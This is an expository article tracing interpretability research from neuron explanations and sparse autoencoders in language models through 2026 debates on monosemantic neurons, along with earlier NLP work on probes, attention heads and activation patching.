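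At OpenAI, Cammarata had started a project to automate such judgments. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. For each neuron, the procedure was as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation.
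2. In a separate run, GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

About 1.7 percent of the neurons scored above 0.7, which means the explanation accounted for roughly half of the variation in the neuron's activations (0.7² = 0.49). This was the project's most generous measure, because the test passages included some that activated the neuron most strongly. On random passages alone, the share was 0.2 percent.

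A low score didn't prove that a neuron was hard to understand. GPT-4 could have written a bad explanation, or made bad predictions from a good one. Explanations written by people scored poorly too.

### Why training for clean neurons failed

Bricken's team first tried to take the SoLU idea further to train models without superposition. In the most extreme version, only one neuron in the layer could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, which stores a feature as a combination of neurons, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

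The paper explains why with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, and each is always followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is

¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This is the lower of the two losses, so training favors the neuron with two meanings. This adds to Chan's examples of polysemanticity without superposition, so evidence against superposition isn't necessarily evidence that each neuron has a single meaning.

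### How a sparse autoencoder works

The team then left the model as it was and looked for better units in its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Let x be the 512 activations for one token. The autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x′ = W f + b

The first line turns the 512 activations into a longer list f, with one number for each learned feature. The second line tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1, and b and c are biases. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

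L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the feature activations times a chosen number λ, so each active feature adds to the loss.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 4, and that the list contains three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reproduce the activations exactly by setting the first two features to 3 and 4, for a total of 7. It can also set only the third feature to 5, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Training leads to the second solution because its penalty is lower. With λ = 0.1, the third feature would settle at 4.95 instead of 5, because lowering the activation slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. The penalty therefore lowers every active feature slightly and can reduce a weak one to zero.

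The autoencoder can also produce features that the model doesn't use. If the two neurons detect different things that often appear together at strengths of 3 and 4, the autoencoder may add the third direction to its list, even if the model never treats the pair as a unit. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are made of features or features are a convenient description.

The researchers trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Some features stopped activating during training, so they periodically reset those features to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. They looked for a single measure of how well an autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them.

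The rater gave the median neuron a score of 0 and the median feature a score of 12. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the feature. Features often also had sensible effects on the model's predictions. This was a useful check because the autoencoder had learned only to copy activations, without information about their effects.

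### Millions of features in Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. The team trained its autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model instead of on a layer of neurons. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. Roughly 65 percent of these never activated in the team's tests, leaving about 12 million that did.

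The best-known feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that the feature affects what the model writes about, but results at such an extreme setting reveal little about what it does in ordinary text.

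The list was also far from complete. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest autoencoder.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't explain how one leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin."

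The team used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the residual stream at one layer and learns to reproduce what the neurons in that layer and later layers add to the stream, rather than copying activations. The team could then replace the model's neurons with about 30 million learned features. With the attention shares fixed at their values for this prompt, the influence of one feature on another is a simple weighted sum, much like a connection in InceptionV1.

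The main path ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that make the model output "Austin." A weaker path ran straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly reasoning in two steps and partly relying on a direct association.

To test the two-step path, the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added California features taken from a similar prompt. The model then output "Sacramento." If the Texas features had been only a by-product, replacing them should not have produced California's capital.

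The version of the model with learned features chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers add unexplained error terms to make each diagram match the original. They wrote that the diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also holds the attention shares fixed, so the diagrams don't show how the model computed those shares.

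### Doubts about autoencoders

When Bricken's team replaced the activations of the 512 neurons with the autoencoder's copy, the model kept about 79 percent of the benefit it gets from that layer. Such percentages are measured against the model's loss when the layer outputs nothing, which is so high that almost any copy looks good. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, removing a layer raises it to 7.0, and using an autoencoder's copy raises it to 2.5. The copy recovers 90 percent of the difference, but a much weaker model may also have a loss of 2.5.

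Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, as much computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought this seemed true but warned that the conversion to computing power is hard to do well.

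In March 2025, Nanda's team published its own negative results on autoencoders. The researchers wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Probes trained on the model's ordinary activations detected it almost perfectly, even in kinds of request missing from the training data. Probes limited to autoencoder features did worse on those new kinds, and retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations didn't close the gap. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

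The test favored the ordinary probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labeled examples of it. An autoencoder is more useful for finding things nobody thought to label, and the researchers agreed it might still help there. But if the autoencoder had really found the model's own units, it should not have lost so much of the information about harmful intent.

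In December 2025, the team described a broader change of plan in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Researchers instead pick a concrete problem that matters for safety, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on a task with a checkable result.

Researchers have also questioned the ratings that made features look much better than neurons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall that in 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues point out that autoencoders and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random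 weights. Earlier in 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues had found that features from untrained transformer language models received automated scores similar to those from trained ones.

Even a random network gives the token "Texas" a different list of numbers from other tokens, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. The feature is easy to describe and tracks something in the text, but the network never learned it. A good rating is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned. This objection is weaker against the Dallas experiment, because a random network could not answer "Austin" or switch to "Sacramento."

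### Going back to the neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons needed no more parts than circuits made of autoencoder features. This weakened the case for accepting an autoencoder's errors, because it showed that neurons were usable too. The team also studied the problem of cities, states and capitals, and found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state.

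In October, Cammarata's essay extended the argument from image models to language models. It includes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, in which about 90 percent of "neuron poles" had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7 percent had two related functions, and his group did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Each neuron in such a model computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and outputs

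a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g acts as a gate. If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −5, the activation is close to zero for both values of u. The neuron then multiplies its activation a by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream. Its negative pole therefore has the opposite effect from its positive pole, and Cammarata counts the two separately.

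He warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages. Some apparent exceptions were errors in the tool's output, because the tool used only the text before a token. When the *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to something unrelated, it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

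### What Goodfire tested

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, published on November 10, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide their neurons into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. The team first set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions depended mostly on the strongest activations.

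The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped these connections into "modes," each performing a different computation. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

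A program that looks for groups will find them in almost anything, so the team also ran baselines with random directions. If random mixtures of neurons had equally few modes, the low count would come from the grouping method and not from the neurons. Bau's team used the same kind of control when it rotated AlexNet's neurons. Random directions are a weak baseline, however. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and found that the neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations.

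Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Using the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test isn't very demanding, because a description as broad as "American states" would usually pass for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if their descriptions were badly wrong.

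In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9 percent, but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000. In the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, the share needed rises from 7.8 to about 18 percent when the count includes an expert that is active on every token, which Tigges's team had left alone.

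In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' selectivity came from the way each model sorts tokens among its experts. A neuron that receives mostly computer code will seem specialized for code. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested whether this also happens in the model Goodfire used.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap, in the Anthropic Fellows Program, asked what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely. The two contexts are otherwise unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

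A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, changing only its sign and strength. If that list stored two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it was active, and later layers would have to separate them. In work published on November 23, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

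To read a neuron's output, they used the J-lens, which estimates how a small change in the residual stream affects the words the model will produce, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) write in *Circuits Updates* that some of the positions in the average are very noisy and make the readings worse. The true share could be higher than 1 percent, because a neuron that adds two concepts will seem to add only one if the lens misses the other. If 1 percent also held for the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 needs for a token, 2,860 of them would add two unrelated concepts.

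### Why the percentages don't match up

The reported shares of understandable neurons, under 2 percent in 2023 and 90 percent in 2026, can't be compared directly because the studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Model | What it judged | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One layer, 512 neurons | Neurons, over their whole range | Human rating, 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
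| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Neurons, on top and random passages | Correlation above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Poles, above a chosen threshold | One main job, offshoots allowed | About 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Open models, including Llama | Single cases of a neuron's output | Two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or less |

Whether a neuron seems to have one job can depend entirely on how we treat its weak activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on two tokens about the *Titanic*, 3 on 48 tokens about various other things, and 0 on another 50 tokens. Someone who considers only the strongest activations will call this a *Titanic* neuron with one job. But an explanation that predicts activity only for the *Titanic* has a correlation of about 0.63 with the actual activations, so the neuron fails OpenAI's test.

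Counting poles separately also makes the later figure look better. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles, though someone judging the whole neuron might call it polysemantic. This problem rarely arose in the 2023 models because their neurons' activations could not go far below zero.

How many neurons count as interpretable depends partly on the standard used. In Elhage's 2022 SoLU study, raters who looked only at strong activations found about 35 percent of the neurons in ordinary models interpretable. A year later, the same group's stricter rubric gave the median neuron a score of 0. The models may also have changed, as Cammarata believes, and agents that can run experiments are better judges than GPT-4 was in 2023. To separate these causes, someone would have to apply one standard to both generations of model. inneratom-ai plans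 to check the 90 percent figure with a new labeling study, which would at least show whether other people agree with Goodfire's judgments.

### The objections

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic praise and several objections in October, before the two November studies appeared. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes the objections that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook for interpretability much.

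The November paper partly answers Potts, because it describes methods and tests that others can repeat. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. A figure like 0.01 percent could be right even if 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, though there is no agreed way to measure it. Up to 286,000 neurons can be involved in a single token, so knowing each neuron's job still leaves most of the work of explaining an answer. Cammarata himself says that some people have taken his claims too far and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

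Nanda's judgment fits his team's pragmatic approach, which would require neurons to be useful on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. DeepMind had found much the same weakness in autoencoder features, although neurons require no extra training. Neurons matched trained methods at steering a model's behavior, and they helped an auditor find behaviors hidden in a model through additional training.

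testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques would work on their unpublished designs. The post also goes back to the field's original purpose, which was partly to anticipate harmful behavior in situations that a model never met in training. Descriptions based on how neurons respond to ordinary text may not hold there.

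### Superposition in one place and not the other

The evidence for clean neurons and the evidence for learned features come largely from different parts of the model. Cammarata's group and the Anthropic fellows studied neurons, while the 34 million features of Claude 3 Sonnet came from the residual stream. Linsefors can therefore expect something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. She cites interference, the greater need for compression in the stream, and results from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components. VPD found fewer active components in the neuron layers than there were neurons, so there were enough neurons for the components.

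That last argument depends on VPD finding everything the layer does, since a method that misses rare components will count too few. Linsefors also restricts her claim to well-trained models near the limit of their capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere. If she is right, Bricken's team looked for superposition in the wrong place when it trained an autoencoder on 512 neurons, but researchers would still need a way to find directions in the residual stream.

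## What language researchers had found before 2021, and how much was rediscovered

Researchers began looking for meaningful directions in language models before the transformer existed. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies programs for handling text, had examined directions, neurons and attention heads before Olah's group turned to language in 2021. Some of them later complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their results.

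### Arithmetic with words

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a program that learns an embedding for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. Some relations between words corresponded to directions. In the standard example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a point close to "queen." Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers, one for royalty and one for gender, with king at (5, 1), man at (1, 1) and woman at (1, −1). Then

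(5, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (5, −1)

which is where "queen" should be.

In *Mechanistic?* (2024), a short history of the two research communities, Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the methods for analyzing such embeddings predated word2vec and that the excitement was brief. Critics soon found that some interesting properties of embeddings had little to do with how models using them behaved. The geometry also depended heavily on how common a word was, not only on its meaning.

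### Neurons in recurrent networks

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one piece at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. The most successful kind, the LSTM, has memory cells that hold one number each, so researchers treat a cell as a neuron. At every step, a cell computes

c(new) = f × c(old) + i × g

where g is a value calculated from the latest input, and f and i are "gates" between 0 and 1. If f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its number. If f is 0 and i is 1, it replaces the number with g.

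Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of Linux. One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly until the line ended. Other cells were active inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the condition of an "if" statement. The training procedure could link characters at most 100 apart, yet one cell kept track of a quotation about 230 characters long. The evidence for these cells was text colored by activation, so a reader could see that a cell tracked quotations but not how often it failed.

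OpenAI researchers found a stronger example two years later. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and found that a single neuron carried nearly all the useful information. A threshold on that neuron classified 92.30 percent of IMDB movie reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons.

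The researchers also held the "sentiment neuron" at 1 or −1 while the network generated text. At 1 the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1 the reviews were mostly negative, though some contained positive sentences. The neuron therefore affected the output as well as tracking the input. But product reviews are unusually full of praise and complaints, so the result doesn't suggest that a network trained on other text would have a single neuron for sentiment.

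### A circuit for singular and plural

The closest forerunner of the Circuits thread is *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, which Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues published in March 2019, a year before *Zoom In*. They studied how a network trained on Wikipedia chooses between "greet" and "greets." In "the boys near the car greet the guy," the verb has to agree with "boys," although "car" is closer.

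The team switched off each of the network's 1,300 neurons in turn. Without neuron 776, accuracy on sentences like this one fell from 92.0 to 48.0 percent, about the same as guessing. Without neuron 988, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy" fell from 87.2 to 54.2 percent. Neuron 776 mattered only for plural subjects and neuron 988 only for singular ones. The team called the two neurons "grandmother" cells, citing Bowers.

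These neurons need a signal that controls when they store a number and when they keep it despite a new noun. The researchers found a third neuron, 1150, that stayed active from the subject to its verb, even with other nouns and verbs in between. Its weights to the two number neurons' f gates were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above average, and its weights to their i gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below. While neuron 1150 is active, it therefore pushes f toward 1 and i toward 0, so the two neurons keep the number they have stored.

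Lakretz's team described this as a "neural circuit" and said it wanted a "mechanistic understanding" of the network. The study has most of what Olah's team later asked for: neurons with a clear role, weights that explain how they work together, and ablations to check the result. But it covers only part of one rule of grammar. In easy sentences, the network could also rely on other neurons, at least ten of which tracked the most recent noun.

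### Probes and what they memorize

Most NLP researchers in this period looked for information across a whole layer instead of in single neurons. They used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the activations. Probes often scored above 95 percent, and many researchers concluded that the model had learned grammar.

The weakness of probing is that a probe can learn the task by itself. A probe can usually identify the word "dog" from its activations, and a flexible probe can memorize that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences. The model, a recurrent network called ELMo, can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing. They called the gap between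 a probe's score on the real task and its score on the random tags "selectivity."

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighted sums only) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one layer of neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe is slightly more accurate, but we learn far less about ELMo from it. Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

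According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers had pointed out by 2018 that many badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Thomas Heap and colleagues raised much the same objection to sparse autoencoders in 2025, based on their results on untrained transformers.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

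### Attention heads that follow grammar

Once transformers replaced recurrent networks, attention heads were an obvious subject to study, because a head's attention weights show which words it connects. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 heads of BERT, a Google transformer that fills in missing words. For each word, they treated the word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of a grammatically related word. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with 40.0 percent for the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. Another linked nouns to words like "the" with 94.3 percent accuracy, compared with 51.7 percent for the best fixed-distance rule.

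No single head tracked all grammatical relations well. The best one found the right partner for 34.5 percent of words, not far above the 26.3 percent for always choosing the next word. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, likewise found heads that tracked particular relations but none that handled grammar as a whole. Clark's team also found that more than half of the attention in several middle layers went to a marker that separates passages. Changing this attention hardly affected the output, so the team suggested that a head attends to the marker when its usual function doesn't apply. A picture of attention can therefore be misleading about what affects the output.

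Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed heads from a translation model to find out which ones were necessary. They gave each head a gate that could close during further training and added a penalty for open gates. They could remove 38 of the 48 heads in the part of the model that processes the English sentence, and translation quality fell by only 0.15 points on BLEU, the usual 100-point scale. The last heads to be removed mostly had a recognizable function, such as attending to a neighboring word or linking a verb to its object. Because this part of the model kept training while heads were removed, the remaining heads may have taken over functions from the others. The experiment therefore shows how few heads are enough for translation, but not that the original model made no use of the rest.

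### Swapping activations to find causes

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) combined the study of a model's parts with tests of its behavior. It used mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics that separates a treatment's direct effect from its indirect effects. For example, if a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the drug affects their health both directly and through the aspirin. In a language model, a neuron or an attention head takes the place of the aspirin.

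After "The nurse said that," GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that," the ratio was 13.1. To measure one neuron's part in this change, the researchers ran the model on the "nurse" sentence but gave the neuron the activation it had in the "man" sentence. The indirect effect is

y(nurse sentence, neuron from man sentence) / y(nurse sentence) − 1

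where y is the ratio of "he" to "she." If the swap raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, for example, the effect would be 1.

The team did the same with attention heads, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and replacing "she" with "he." In GPT-2 small, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. In a version of the model with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads. Two years later, Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small to find the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John.

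### The complaint

Saphra and Wiegreffe had both worked on NLP interpretability before 2021, so they write from the perspective of the older community, but they are friendly to the newcomers and credit them with making the subject popular. They collected public complaints from 2023 and 2024. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again." Yonatan Belinkov, who had worked on the mediation study with Vig, praised a paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations but wrote that it ignored about five years of earlier work.

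They argue that circuits were new in image research, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, but that in language the newcomers' goals and methods were "a direct continuation of the existing field." *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 review, reports the reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight than the older methods. The review also says that the NLP community formed as a result of mechanistic work on images, which is hard to reconcile with a literature that already included Karpathy's cells in 2015 and probes in 2016.

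How far the complaint is justified depends on the method.

### Activation patching

The complaint is strongest for activation patching, the technique of copying an activation from one run of a model into another. Vig's team used it with the nurse and the man. In his 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year by Kevin Meng and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead point to 2020 work by Vig's team and by Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

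Mechanistic interpretability researchers now largely agree that activation patching overlaps with earlier methods from language research. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which Nanda co-wrote, calls the technique "a variant of causal mediation analysis" and cites Vig. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda use "activation patching" and "causal mediation analysis" interchangeably and list a related study from 2019. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and Geiger's term, "interchange intervention," as interchangeable too.

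The newcomers added finer tools, especially path patching, which Wang's team used to trace its circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda also explain why the direction of the swap matters. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right name. If a researcher runs the normal prompt and spoils only the first head, the second still supplies the name, so the first seems useless. If the researcher instead runs a changed prompt, which spoils both heads, and then restores the first, the right name returns, so the first head seems sufficient.

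Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, connected this to a quantity already known in the statistics of mediation:

effect of spoiling = effect of restoring + interaction

If the right name counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the example gives 0 = 1 + (−1). On the task with Mary and John, the correlation between the two effects' rankings of GPT-2 medium's heads was only 0.15. Negative interaction also explains why Wang's team had such trouble finding the backup heads. Statisticians had described such interactions by 2013 in the literature the method came from, but both communities missed the warning. Vig's team assumed there were no interactions after finding little difference in its own data, where replacing "she" with "he" changed the prompt too slightly for much interaction to appear.

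### Sparse features

NLP researchers had also tried to break up lists of numbers into sparse, readable parts. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) describes a way to turn word embeddings into lists of mostly zeros. These lists were easier to interpret than the original embeddings in a test where people had to spot the word that didn't belong. *Word Equations* (2020) uses the same two loss terms as a sparse autoencoder, a reconstruction error and a penalty on the size of the entries. It builds each embedding from the embeddings of other words, so each entry is already labeled with a word.

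A word has the same embedding in every sentence, so these methods could show that "bank" has several senses but not which one a model was using. Autoencoders work on activations, which change with the context. They also use a trained network to calculate the list in one pass, whereas the older methods solve a separate optimization problem for each word. That is manageable for a vocabulary but not for the 8 billion sets of activations that Bricken's team used. Finally, researchers can change an autoencoder feature in a working model, as Anthropic did with its Golden Gate Bridge feature.

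Saphra and Wiegreffe list sparse encoding among the long-standing interests of NLP researchers. The 2015 paper credits work from the 1990s outside language, so neither community invented the idea. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) classifies the autoencoders as correlational, like the older probes, because finding a feature doesn't show that it affects the output. Researchers have to test that separately.

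### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations as it runs. They might subtract the average activations for rude replies from those for polite ones, then add the difference to make the model more polite. Saphra and Wiegreffe think steering vectors clearly draw on the word arithmetic of 2013, which also used the difference between two lists of numbers to represent a concept.

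Researchers had used word-vector arithmetic only to find the word nearest to the result, while steering changes what a model writes. Steering also had precedents. Radford's team had controlled the tone of reviews through one neuron in 2017. In 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a recurrent network's activations while it processed a sentence, to study how it matches verbs to subjects. The later work was new mainly in showing that one fixed direction could control broad behavior in much larger models. For instance, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction determines whether chat models refuse a request. The precedents suggest that Belinkov's complaint about five years of missing citations, which concerned a paper of this kind, had some justification.

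### Induction heads

The newcomers' case is strongest for the induction circuit. One half of it, a head that attends to the previous token, was already known. Clark's team had found four heads in BERT that gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and Voita's team had found similar heads in translation models. Olsson and colleagues cite both papers, as well as Htut's.

The earlier studies mostly described heads one at a time. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, mentions the idea that several heads together might encode a complex grammatical relation, but says the supporting work was limited to qualitative analysis. Elhage's team explained how one head's output becomes another head's input, and confirmed it in the weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge this advance, writing that the work on induction heads went beyond describing individual heads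 to interpreting "the interaction between pairs of such heads."

Lakretz's team had already read an algorithm from the weights of a language model, though only for three neurons. Mueller and colleagues consider a much older paper arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study. In that 1986 paper, which popularized backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, David Rumelhart and colleagues inspected every weight and activation in their small networks.

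### Starting from the network

The newcomers differed more in what they were trying to explain. NLP researchers usually began with a property that linguists or social scientists cared about, such as grammatical number or gender bias, and looked for it in the model, so they could find only what they had thought to look for. Olah's group began with the network and wanted to account for all of it, including parts that matched no known concept. When Elhage's team studied the weights of tiny attention-only transformers, it found mistakes such as "keep … in bay," which no linguistic theory would have led it to look for.

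So far, however, the difference has mostly been in ambition. Wang's team also started from a chosen task, and nobody has explained an entire large language model. A researcher who wants to know whether a model stores grammatical number may still learn more from a well-controlled probe than from a list of millions of features.

The two groups of researchers also overlapped. OpenAI published the sentiment neuron three years before its Circuits thread, and Radford's paper on the neuron cites the 2014 study that found object detectors in scene networks. Belinkov, Samuel Marks of Anthropic, and David Bau, who had led *Network Dissection*, all worked on *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. Barez and colleagues now count Karpathy's quotation-mark cells as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, although his paper came out five years before anyone used the term in public.

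## What "mechanistic" means and who belongs to the field

Newcomers to interpretability often ask what makes some of the research "mechanistic," since language researchers had studied similar models with overlapping methods. The answer is partly technical and partly about who the researchers were and how they entered the field.

### A name to set circuits apart from saliency maps

Researchers, including Lakretz's team, used the word "mechanistic" before the field had its name. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability," which Saphra and Wiegreffe trace to the Circuits thread that began in March 2020. Olah has since confirmed that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps.

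At the time, image models dominated machine learning. At ICML 2020, one of the main machine learning conferences, more than three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

But researchers had begun to distrust saliency maps. In the best-known test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backward, and made a new map for the same photograph of a dog after each step. A map that shows what the network has learned about dogs should change a great deal once that learning is erased. Maps made with guided backpropagation, a relative of Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution, changed little when the higher layers became random. They still outlined the dog, much as a simple edge detector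 would.

The plain gradient map, the simplest kind, passed this test. Passing shows that a map depends on what the network has learned, but not that it is a good explanation.

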